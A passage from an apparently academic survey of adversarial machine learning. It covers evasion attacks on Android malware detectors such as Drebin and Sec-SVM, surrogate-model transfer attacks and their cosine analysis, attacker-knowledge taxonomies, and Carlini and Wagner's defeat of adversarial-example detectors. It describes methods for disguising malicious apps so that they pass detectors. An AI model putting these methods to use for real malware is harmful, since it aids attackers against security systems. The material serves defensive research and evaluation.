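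Some apps need more changes than others to evade detection, so in a test on thousands of apps the detection rate falls gradually for each attacker. The curves start at the same point, with zero changes, and are probably furthest apart at moderate budgets. The limited-knowledge attacker's exact weights matter little as long as the most important features rank near the top, as they probably did in the 2013 PDF experiment on a linear SVM. Later research examined how closely a surrogate classifier has to match its target in general.

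### When the ranking is worth nothing

If all the weights have the same absolute size, knowing their order gives an attacker no advantage. Spreading the total weight in the example evenly would give each feature a weight of −0.525, and any two of them would bring the score below zero. Both attackers would then need two changes, whereas before the PK attacker needed one and the mimicry attacker four. An attacker would still have to know which features count towards "benign" and which towards "malware", but could often learn that from frequency counts alone.

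Sec-SVM moves Drebin towards this extreme, which probably explains why it helped most against the PK and LK attackers, who had the most accurate rankings to lose. A small gap between informed and uninformed attackers can therefore mean either that uninformed attackers do well or that the detector has made the extra information useless, so the gap alone does not show that a detector is weak. An evaluator has to look at the detection rates to tell which explanation applies.

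Demontis and colleagues accept that Sec-SVM is still unsatisfactory against PK and LK attackers. They suggest retraining it often and varying the sources of its training data, so that an attacker's information goes out of date. This should help most against an attacker who has obtained the classifier's current weights, and may help less against an LK attacker, who never had the weights and can also retrain a surrogate classifier.

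### When mimicry defeats any classifier

With a large enough budget, mimicry makes malicious apps resemble benign ones more closely than the PK attack does, so it is not just a weaker version of that attack. Demontis and colleagues divided Drebin's features into eight groups, such as permissions and network addresses, and measured what share of each group an average app contained. After many mimicry changes, the shares for malicious apps came very close to those for benign apps, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest. The PK attack left a larger difference because it only has to lower one particular classifier's score, which doesn't require making an app look ordinary in other respects.

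If malicious and benign apps had exactly the same distribution of feature vectors, no classifier using those features could separate them. At a 1% false positive rate, it would detect 1% of the malware. More generally,

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + V

where V is the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of feature vectors. The limit holds for linear and nonlinear classifiers alike, and more training data does not remove it. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the weakness then lies in the choice of features, and that designers need features that are harder to manipulate.

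The evidence for near-identity is fairly indirect, because two collections of apps can have the same average share of features in each group and still differ in which features occur together. The attack can also overshoot. If run to completion, it adds every feature that is more frequent in benign apps, and no real benign app is likely to contain them all. The result does show that an attacker can move malware a long way towards benign apps in this feature space without any knowledge of the classifier.

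### From feature changes to working apps

The advanced attacks in this study changed feature vectors and did not produce modified apps. Demontis and colleagues argued that making many changes would be hard in practice. For example, a new call has to use parts of the program's temporary storage that the existing code does not need, and if one value has the wrong type, Android may close the app. Sec-SVM's protection depends on this argument, because needing fifteen changes instead of two makes little difference to an attacker who can easily make fifteen.

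Pierazzi and colleagues tested the argument with a perfect-knowledge attacker who had to deliver a complete app. The attacker started from the 500 features that counted most strongly towards "benign". For each feature, the attacker looked for up to five benign apps that had it and extracted the relevant code with everything it needed to work. The attacker then inserted each piece into an almost empty app to see which other features came with it, and discarded pieces that raised the score overall.

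To disguise a malicious app, the attack ranked the remaining pieces by their total effect on the app's score and added them until the classifier would label the app benign. Each piece sat behind a condition that was always false but hard for an analysis program to resolve, so the new code never ran. To avoid suspicion, the attack excluded any piece that would add more than one permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous.

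This attack copies parts of benign apps, and Pierazzi and colleagues describe it as mimicking the appearance of those apps. But the attacker uses Drebin's exact weights to decide what to copy, so it is a PK attack under the 2017 definitions. The word "mimicry" can refer to how an attacker changes an app or to what the attacker knows, and an attack can fit the first meaning without fitting the second.

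The attack's perfect success rate against Drebin and Sec-SVM counts only the apps that the researchers' software managed to modify. When the attack aimed only to cross the threshold, the software successfully modified 89.5% of the apps for Drebin and 80.4% for Sec-SVM. When it aimed for a score typical of benign apps, those figures were 85% and 73.3%. The researchers blame the failures on bugs in FlowDroid, the program they used to analyze and insert code. The software failed more often against Sec-SVM, which required more additions, so hardening the classifier did make the attack somewhat less reliable with the tools then available.

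Sec-SVM also appeared to lose more detection of unmodified malware in this study than in the original one. Of 5,952 unmodified malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM 4,108, so Drebin missed about 10% and Sec-SVM 31%. Both classifiers used a threshold of zero rather than a fixed false positive rate, which may account for part of the difference.

Since the attack only adds code, a defender could use a monotonic classifier, one whose score can only rise when an app gains features. Pierazzi and colleagues note that, in earlier work on Windows malware, such a classifier reduced detection by 13% on average and produced many false alarms. They also suggest that an attacker might get around it by moving a small amount of malicious code into a benign app, much as reverse mimicry does with PDFs.

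Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, which used about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They added an evaluation of adversarial training, in which the defender includes attack samples in the training data. They again concluded that an attacker could automatically generate thousands of realistic variants, taking a few minutes each on average.

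### Checking that the apps still work

Scano and colleagues ran the 2019 attack code in 2026, with much less success. The code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and those 4 could be installed but failed when run. They traced the build failures to a conflict between the always-false conditions and the program that inserted the code. After they fixed it, every app built and evaded its detector, but none ran properly, because FlowDroid had also inserted system classes that Android would not load.

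After a second repair, all 50 apps in a runtime test ran without crashing. Of these, 32 made the same monitored calls as the original apps according to the paper's results table, or 38 according to its text. The original study had checked its apps by installing and starting them on an emulator. The new results do not establish why the two studies' outcomes differ so much, but they show that the published method needed considerable repair before it posed the threat that its success rate suggested.

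The repaired attack also altered more features than calculated. The calculated averages were 5.0 features against Drebin and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the actual averages were 20.7 and 26.6. The calculation included the features that came with each piece of benign code, but not those that FlowDroid added when it imported the supporting code.

Scano and colleagues' attack, DroidBreaker, ranks possible edits to the app rather than ranking features. They describe the edits with a matrix E, which has a row for each feature and a column for each edit. An entry is +1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it does neither. For a linear detector with weights w, the product wᵀE gives each edit's effect on the score, including side effects, although a correction is needed when two edits add the same feature. Suppose hiding one suspicious call would lower the score by 0.8, but the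 code that hides it introduces a feature with a weight of +0.8. A ranking of features would put this edit near the top, but its value in wᵀE is zero.

With this ranking and perfect knowledge, DroidBreaker evaded both detectors with all 100 test apps. It changed an average of 1.0 feature against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, the same averages as for an attack that altered only feature vectors. In a stricter runtime test, 46 of 50 modified apps behaved like the originals. Sec-SVM still required about six times as many changes as Drebin, roughly in line with the 2017 result, but an attacker with suitable software could make six small edits without much difficulty.

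Pierazzi and colleagues had ruled out obfuscation because security companies often treat it as a warning sign, and they required modified apps to look plausible to a human. Scano and colleagues reject that requirement. They argue that evading a detector and deceiving an analyst are different goals, and that nobody had tested with human analysts whether transplanted code looks less suspicious. Whether plausibility is required affects how much modification an evaluator should allow, because an attacker can make many more changes if only an automatic detector will examine the app.

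DroidBreaker also has a version for an attacker who knows neither the features nor the weights but can submit modified apps and see their scores. Allowed up to 300 edits, this attacker evaded Drebin with 94% of the apps and Sec-SVM with 96% within ten queries, or about 86% and 88% after allowing for apps that no longer worked. Across four detectors, it modified an average of 337 components per app, such as permissions and calls, compared with 8.6 for the perfect-knowledge attacker against Drebin and Sec-SVM. Part of that difference comes from the method, which searches for any set of edits that works, not the smallest. But the less-informed attacker succeeded almost as often by making many more changes, and with that many edits allowed, Sec-SVM was no harder to evade than standard Drebin.

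## How much an attack loses on a surrogate classifier, 2016 to 2019

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that a limited-knowledge (LK) attacker did almost as well as one with perfect knowledge (PK), but tests on other systems have shown much larger losses. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers worked out what the loss depends on and measured how much each missing item of knowledge weakens the attack.

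### Training a surrogate on a remote classifier's answers

In the PDF and Android studies, the LK attacker began with a collection of files much like the target's training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker knows what task the classifier performs, has about a hundred suitable inputs, and can see the label the classifier gives to any input, but not the score.

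A hundred inputs are too few to train a useful surrogate, so the attacker makes more:

1. Send the inputs to the target and record the labels.
2. Train a surrogate on these labelled inputs.
3. Make a new input from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step up or down, following the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the label that the target gave.
4. Add the new inputs to the set and repeat.

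The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the target's decision boundary. Surrogates trained on inputs with added random noise instead failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

To test the attack on a classifier they could not inspect, the researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a neural network automatically and returned only its predictions. The network recognised 94.97% of digits. A surrogate that started from 150 images in the same public collection recognised only 81.20%, and one that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad recognised 67.00%. Even so, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the attack images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second.

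Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate. The table gives the share of attack images that each target misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
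| 2,000, chosen more efficiently | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression surrogate did so well after only 800 queries. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on a spam filter needed a median of 25,000 queries or more to disguise one message. An attacker with a surrogate makes the queries only once and can then create any number of attack images.

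These success rates are weak evidence about attacks on malware classifiers. The attacker could change every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and succeeded if the target chose any of the nine wrong digits. A malware author has to reach one label, "benign", and cannot adjust every feature slightly. The tests on hosted models also did not measure how much the attacker lost by using a surrogate, because nobody outside the companies could run the PK attack for comparison.

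The researchers could compare attacks with and without a surrogate on networks they trained themselves, and in one case the surrogate helped. They had trained a network to resist changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. With changes of 0.3, an attack that used the network's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, while one developed on a surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time. The training had flattened the network's gradient near the training images, but the surrogate had not been trained this way and still had a gradient the attack could follow. The PK attack in the 2013 PDF study had the same problem with flat neural networks. When the researchers trained the network against changes of 0.3 instead, both attacks almost always failed at that strength.

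### The angle between two classifiers

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived how much of an attack's effect carries over from a surrogate to the target. The result is exact for a linear classifier when the attack's budget is measured as Euclidean distance.

Let the target's score be f(x) = w·x + b. The attacker adds a change δ of length at most ε, which changes the score by w·δ. The PK attacker gets the largest reduction by moving directly against w:

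δ = −ε w/‖w‖, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖

The LK attacker has only the surrogate's weights ŵ, and moves directly against those:

δ = −ε ŵ/‖ŵ‖, which lowers the target's score by ε (w·ŵ)/‖ŵ‖

Dividing the second reduction by the first gives

(w·ŵ) / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖) = cos(w, ŵ)

The limited-knowledge attacker reduces the target's score by the perfect-knowledge attacker's reduction multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's weight vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, the attack has no effect on the target's score. If the cosine is negative, the attack makes the input look more malicious to the target.

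Suppose w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the budget is 1. The PK attacker lowers the score by 5. An attacker whose surrogate has weights ŵ = (4, 3) lowers it by (3×4 + 4×3)/5 = 4.8, or 96% as much, even though the surrogate ranks the two features in the wrong order of importance. With ŵ = (1, 0), the reduction is 3, or 60%. Only the direction of ŵ matters, so a surrogate with weights (8, 6) would give the same reduction as one with (4, 3).

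An attack can reduce the score by less and still succeed as often. If a malicious file scores 4 points above the threshold, the PK attacker and the attacker with ŵ = (4, 3) both evade detection, while the attacker with ŵ = (1, 0) fails because it would need a budget of 1.33, compared with 0.8 for the PK attacker. In general, the LK attacker needs 1/cos(w, ŵ) times the PK attacker's budget if the cosine is positive.

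The fraction also depends on how the evaluator measures the budget. The same three weight vectors give these reductions:

| Budget | PK attacker | ŵ = (4, 3) | ŵ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance of 1 | 5 | 4.8 (96%) | 3 (60%) |
| Total change of 1 across all features | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| Change of up to 1 in each feature | 7 | 7 (100%) | 3 (43%) |

When the total change across features is limited, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight, so a surrogate that ranks the wrong feature first weakens the attack. The attacks on Drebin resemble this case because they change features in order of estimated weight. When each feature has its own limit, the attacker only needs to know whether to increase or decrease each one.

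For a classifier with a curved boundary, the gradients of the two models' loss at the input replace w and ŵ. The attacker tries to raise this loss, which grows as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer. The formula is then an approximation, which works best if the gradient changes little over the distance the attack covers.

### Smooth targets and stable surrogates

The cosine gives only the share of the perfect-knowledge attacker's effect that a limited-knowledge attacker achieves. The size of that effect depends on the target's gradient. If the gradient is small, the target's score changes slowly in every direction, which limits every attacker. Stronger regularization, which penalises complicated solutions during training, tends to make the gradient smaller.

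The surrogate can also mislead the attacker if its loss depends heavily on the particular files used to train it. Demontis and colleagues measure this dependence by retraining the surrogate on different samples from the same source and calculating the variance of its loss at the attacked input. If the variance is high, the attack may exploit a weakness that exists only in that surrogate.

They tested these ideas first on images of the digits 8 and 9, using 5,900 images to train each target, another 5,900 to train each surrogate, and 1,000 for testing. They trained a more complex and a simpler version of each type of classifier. The attacker knew that the features were pixels, but did not know the target's type or training data and could not query the target.

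Simpler classifiers were harder to evade than complex ones of the same type, and attacks developed on them as surrogates transferred better. The reported significance levels imply that both results held in all ten repetitions for each of the five types tested. Training the simpler surrogates on only a fifth of their images made little difference to the attacks developed on them. The cosine between the gradients correlated with the ratio of the LK attack's success to the PK attack's, as expected from the derivation.

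A second experiment used Drebin's Android apps, with 5,000 features, and let the attacker add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps. The main results were the same, and the simpler surrogate did better in at least nine of the ten repetitions for each type. On digits, attacks from most surrogates easily evaded random forests, because many trees split on tiny differences in a pixel's value. One tree checked whether a pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were harder to evade on Drebin, because the attack changed too few features to affect most of the trees.

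An LK attacker cannot calculate the cosine because it requires the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues advise using a strongly regularized surrogate. But resistance to attack does not by itself make a classifier a good surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they withstood a direct attack, and found no consistent relation between that ranking and how well attacks developed on them transferred.

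### Dividing up limited knowledge

The attacker in these transfer experiments did not know the target's type, which makes it a surrogate-learner attacker in the terms of Biggio and Roli. Their full scheme has four levels:

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Substitute | Known | Known |
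| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Substitute | Known | Substitute |
| Zero knowledge | Substitute | Partly known | Substitute |

Only the perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker has the trained parameters. The surrogate-learner case also includes attackers who know the algorithm but cannot easily run their attack on it, as with the gradient attack on PDFrate's random forest.

The names for attackers vary in meaning between papers, so two papers can both report results for a "surrogate learner" attack when their attackers know quite different things. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), the surrogate-learner attacker has the target's real training data and lacks only the algorithm.

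Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a model that allows for partial knowledge of each item. Its name stands for four components:

- Features: which features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses for the surrogate, and how close it is to the target's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
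- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage describes what the attacker can do rather than what the attacker knows. The model suits commercial malware detectors, which often combine well-known features with secret ones. Biggio and Roli's limited-knowledge cases instead all assume that the attacker knows every feature.

### Which missing item costs most

Suciu and colleagues tested an evasion attack on a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, restricting one component at a time. The attack changes a few influential pixels to make the network report a digit of the attacker's choice. They ran 100 attacks in each of 11 experiments:

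| Restriction on the attacker | Success on the attacker's own network | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Could not see a border of pixels (two widths) | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| Used a network with fewer layers | 99% | 10% |
| Used a network with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Had only part of the training data (three versions) | 90% to 96% | 18% to 19% |
| Could change only 18%, 41% or 62% of the image | 80% in each case | 4%, 34% and 80% |

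Attackers' success fell more when they lacked knowledge of the features than when they lacked either of the other two kinds of knowledge. They could not have detected this drop by testing on their own networks, where most attacks still worked.

The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Even an attacker with most of the training data and the right network design fell from 80% to 19%. Much of the loss may therefore come from attacking a separately trained network. No experiment measured that loss separately by giving the attacker everything except the trained parameters. The digits in this collection also have mostly blank margins, so the narrower border probably held little useful information.

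The results appear to contradict Papernot and colleagues, who had concluded that the surrogate's design matters little. Their own figures show that it matters more when the attack makes small changes. In one test, nine surrogate designs gave success rates from 43% to 76%, but with larger changes the designs that differed from the target's all reached 72% to 80%. They also tried the attack that Suciu and colleagues later used. On average, 14.7% of the attack images fooled the target when the attack could alter about 7% of the pixels, and 55.5% did when it could alter about 29%. The attacks in the 2018 study also made small changes, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Suciu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the earlier method of generating training images made the surrogate a closer copy of the target.

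The Drebin experiments used poisoning rather than evasion, but again attackers lost the most when they didn't know all the features. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 3% for those who knew a fifth of the features and 12% for those who knew three fifths. The success rate was 21% to 29% for attackers with less or different training data, and 33% to 35% for those with a different algorithm or different settings. In a poisoning test on images, however, hiding part of each picture from the attacker made little difference.

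In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov ranked features first and training data second, but they did not test an attacker who lacked the features. The 2018 study did, and its results support ranking features first in both the evasion test and the Drebin test. They support ranking training data second only in the Drebin test. In the evasion test, missing training data and using the wrong network design caused losses too similar to rank.

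The cosine formula helps explain why missing features can cost so much. A surrogate gives no weight to a feature the attacker does not know about. For a linear target, the best cosine such an attacker can reach is

‖w_known‖ / ‖w‖

where w_known contains only the target's weights for the known features. In the example with w = (3, 4), an attacker who does not know about the second feature cannot do better than 0.6. More training data can improve the estimated weights of the known features but cannot raise that limit. If the target barely uses the hidden features, as seems to have been the case with PDFrate, the limit stays close to 1.

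Most studies of malware classifiers do not test attackers who do not know the target's features. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that surrogates in the work it reviews use the same features as the target and usually differ only in having less training data or a different design.

### What a surrogate and its target need to share

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, so attacks would hardly ever transfer if unrelated models had unrelated gradients. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with attacks on a network's internal layers. Using the same cosine formula, it shows that if two networks represent the same information in randomly rotated coordinates, the average size of the cosine is about √(2/(πH)) in H dimensions,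 or only about 0.035 when H is 512.

They then trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting points. Attacks that changed the image worked nearly as well on other networks as on those used to develop them, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. The networks had learned to respond similarly to images but represented them differently in their internal layers. Evasion attacks on files and messages also change the input, which the surrogate and the target receive in the same form.

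Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured which similarities between surrogate and target help an attack transfer. They trained 60 classifiers to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, varying the network design, the initial training data and the kinds of manipulation in the final training data. They then tested two attacks on all 3,540 pairs of a surrogate and a different target. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, sharing the exact network design mattered most and raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. The other attack had to keep working after small random rotations, shifts and added noise. For that attack, sharing the initial training data raised the success rate by 21 points and sharing the final training data raised it by 19.

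Averaged over all surrogates, success was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. These averages describe an attacker who picks one surrogate at random and never tries another. Success rose to 64.48% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as evasive if either attack on any surrogate had produced a version that fooled the target. This figure excludes surrogates that had the target's network design or all of its manipulated training images. It is an upper limit for this set of surrogates, because the attacker would have 60 or 80 versions of each image and would have to find out which one works.

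Limited-knowledge attacks on Android malware detectors succeed more often when the attacker may keep trying. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) let each attacker add code from benign apps to a malicious app and submit up to 20 versions, seeing only the target's verdicts. The strongest earlier attack, APG, uses a surrogate's scores to decide what to add. It evaded the target with 77.7% of the apps when the surrogate differed from the target only in its training data, and with 65.2% on average across all combinations, in which the classifier, the features or the training period could also differ.

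The averages hide large differences between targets. With a surrogate of the same type, APG succeeded 99.1% of the time against a linear SVM, 65.8% against a random forest and 25.2% against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. McFadden and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses modifications and decides when to submit an app. Using the same kinds of surrogate and the same benign code, this attacker evaded DRMD 90.2% of the time. Most of APG's failures against DRMD therefore came from how it used the surrogate rather than from the attacker's limited knowledge.

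## Attackers who know about the defence, 2017 to 2025

The attackers described so far differed in what they knew about a classifier. Some systems add a defence that checks each input for signs of tampering, and an attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier can still fail because they don't know about this check. PDFrate's "uncertain" range is one such defence, and its developers tested it only on files from attackers who did not know about it.

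Image recognition researchers faced this problem in 2017. Most attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, proposed in seven papers, against three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the original classifier but does not know that a detector protects it.
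- A perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker knows about the detector and has the parameters of both.
- A limited-knowledge (LK) attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to the 2013 PDF study, but that study defined only perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers. Despite the name, the zero-knowledge attacker knows more about the classifier than the limited-knowledge attacker of 2013. If the detector is separate from the classifier, even the limited-knowledge attacker of 2017 has the classifier, because they wanted to measure how much security the detector adds.

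They tested the attackers in a fixed order. The zero-knowledge test came first because any useful detector should pass it. The PK test came second and the LK test last. The LK test is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the PK attack succeeds. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, an LK attacker can use it too. If the PK attack fails, an attacker with less information should also fail. That last inference assumes that the PK attack was a good one, an assumption that later tests often showed to be false.

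### One detector against three attackers

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from the training data, so a network could learn to recognise them. They generated adversarial inputs for a trained network, labelled them as an extra class, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. A network that reads handwritten digits can then answer with one of the ten digits or "adversarial". They tested the method on three datasets, including handwritten digits and Drebin's Android apps, and reported detecting more than 80% of adversarial inputs on two of them.

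Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for digits and tested it with their own attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the network report a particular wrong digit:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The loss ℓ falls as the network's score for the chosen digit rises relative to its other scores, and c sets the weight of the loss relative to the size of the change. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image, so its success rate means little without the distortion, which is the average distance between x and x′.

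| Attacker | Result with the detector | Distortion without the detector | Distortion with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | 98.5% of attacks detected | 2.05 | Not applicable |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% success | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Limited knowledge | 98% success | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The detector missed 1.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks, and the network classified half of those correctly, so fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. The perfect-knowledge attacker ran the same attack directly on the new network and always succeeded, with only 10% more distortion. For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half and trained a network, with the extra class, on each half. They developed the attack on one network and tried it on the other.

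The limited-knowledge attacker had to change the images more than twice as much as the perfect-knowledge attacker. Almost all of the extra distortion came from not having the network's parameters, since the detector increased the distortion the limited-knowledge attacker needed by only 4%.

Grosse and colleagues had also considered attackers with full access to the network, but they used two quicker and weaker attacks. The rebuilt detector caught almost all the images made with them. In a note to their paper, Grosse and colleagues later accepted that stronger attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks need more computation. Carlini and Wagner tested only images, so their results do not show how well the detector would work on Android apps.

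### Results for all ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner used the handwritten digits and a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. In the table, "principal components" are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from the most variation to the least.

| What the defence does | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a class for adversarial images | 98.5% detected on digits | Succeeds; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
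| Examines the image with a second network | 98% detected on digits | Succeeds; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Examines the classifier's inner layers with a second network | 81% detected on photographs, with 28% false positives | Succeeds; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Looks for unusual principal components in the image | Works on digits, not on photographs | Succeeds by changing only the leading components |
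| Classifies using only the leading components | Not reported | Needs less distortion than against an ordinary image network |
| Looks for unusual principal components in the inner layers | 62% detected on digits at the first stage, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Compares a whole batch of images with normal ones | Fails on batches of 100 digits and 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
| Measures how close the last hidden layer's output is to that of training images | Works on digits, not on photographs | Succeeds on digits; distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
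| Measures how much the answers vary when parts of the network are switched off | 75% detected on digits, 95% on photographs | 98% success; distortion on digits rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blurs the image before classifying it | Stops 80% of attacks that only just cross the boundary | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. One reason was that the designers had tested them against weak attacks. The detector that examines a network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but could not match that rate against a stronger attack even when it wrongly flagged 28% of normal inputs.

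Another reason was that some detectors relied on peculiarities of the digit images. The border pixels in this collection are nearly always black, and a typical attack makes them slightly lighter. The fourth detector in the table responded mainly to those border pixels. An attacker who knew this could leave the border unchanged, and the photographs had no such border to reveal the attack.

Against perfect-knowledge attackers, Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten defences added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. The ninth defence, which switches off parts of the network, was the only one they did not consider completely broken. On photographs, it increased the distortion an attack needed about fivefold, but the changes were still too small for a person to notice.

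### Other meanings of "zero knowledge" and "grey-box"

Later papers use these terms for very different attackers. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (Berger, Hajaj and Dvir, 2020), a paper on Android malware, describes a zero-knowledge attacker as one with no data before the attack. Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker also starts with little information, but can query the classifier and learn from its outputs. The zero-knowledge attacker of 2017, by contrast, has every parameter of the original classifier.

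The meaning of "grey-box" varies just as much. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, use it for an attacker who has the whole network but does not know about the defence, and call the limited-knowledge attacker "black-box". In Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues' *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the network's design. That survey avoids some of the confusion by describing knowledge of the classifier separately from knowledge of the detector, so it can describe an attacker who has full knowledge of one and none of the other.

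### Why more knowledge should not hurt an attacker

A better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information and do what a less-informed attacker would do. Let S(K) be the set of attacks that someone with knowledge K can carry out, and v(K) the success rate of the best one. If K′ contains everything in K and more, then S(K′) contains every attack in S(K), so

v(K) ≤ v(K′)

Success can therefore never fall as knowledge increases, provided that both attackers have the same goal, budget and abilities, and that one knows everything the other knows. The success of reverse mimicry against PDFrate is not a counterexample, because the attackers compared there had different abilities. In the test of Grosse and colleagues' detector, the zero-knowledge attacker had the exact original network and the limited-knowledge attacker did not, so neither knew everything the other knew.

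The inequality concerns the best possible attacks, whereas an experiment measures the attacks that researchers managed to devise. If m(K) is the measured success rate, then apart from sampling error m(K) ≤ v(K), and the difference can be large. Nothing prevents a poor PK attack from scoring below a good LK attack. But if that happens, then

m(K′) < m(K) ≤ v(K) ≤ v(K′)

and the PK result must be too low. When a weak attacker beats a strong one, the test of the strong one is faulty.

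Suppose a gradient attack on the target gets 40 of 100 malicious files past it, an attack developed on a surrogate gets 55 of the same files past the target, and 25 files get through with both. A perfect-knowledge attacker could run both attacks and get 40 + 55 − 25 = 70 files through. Reporting each attack's success rate separately would give a highest figure of only 55%. An evaluator should therefore count a file as evasive if any of the attacks succeeds, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

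The rule works in only one direction, because even when the perfect-knowledge attack does better than the limited-knowledge attack, both may be much weaker than the best possible attack.

### A perfect-knowledge attack with the wrong loss

The ninth detector in the table shows how a PK attack can go wrong. In this test, the detector runs each image through the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of units each time (a technique called dropout). Ordinary images should get nearly the same answer every time, so the detector flags an image if the answers vary too much.

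Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked that, as they had done with earlier detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. It measures how much the network's probabilities vary, and this variation can differ by several orders of magnitude between images. No value of c in the attack's objective could balance it against the size of the change to the image, so gradient descent rarely found a successful image.

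They then wrote a different loss. They took several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and searched for an image that every copy would misclassify in the same way. Such an image was also likely to get consistent answers from the detector's random runs. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker had the same knowledge in both attempts. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first, they would have reported that the detector caught most of this attacker's attempts. A limited-knowledge (LK) attacker using the second loss fooled a separately trained network with 90% of digit images, and with 98% if allowed 15% more distortion. Judged against the first PK attempt alone, the LK attacker would have appeared far stronger than the PK attacker, which is impossible if both use their knowledge well.

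The dropout detector made the PK attacker's job harder. The attacker can't know in advance which units a future run will switch off, so they need an image that fools many versions of the network, as an LK attacker does anyway. Carlini and Wagner counted this as a success for the defence because it made the PK attack nearly as hard as the LK attack. Sec-SVM had a similar effect on Drebin by making the exact weights less useful to an attacker.

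### Defences that only disabled the test, 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences, accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, that all claimed to resist white-box attackers. It left out defences with mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient missing, random or too extreme to follow, so ordinary gradient attacks failed. Improved attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

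In one of the seven, thermometer encoding, the published results already contained a warning. The defence replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The network's output then changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured the network's accuracy under attack:

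| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
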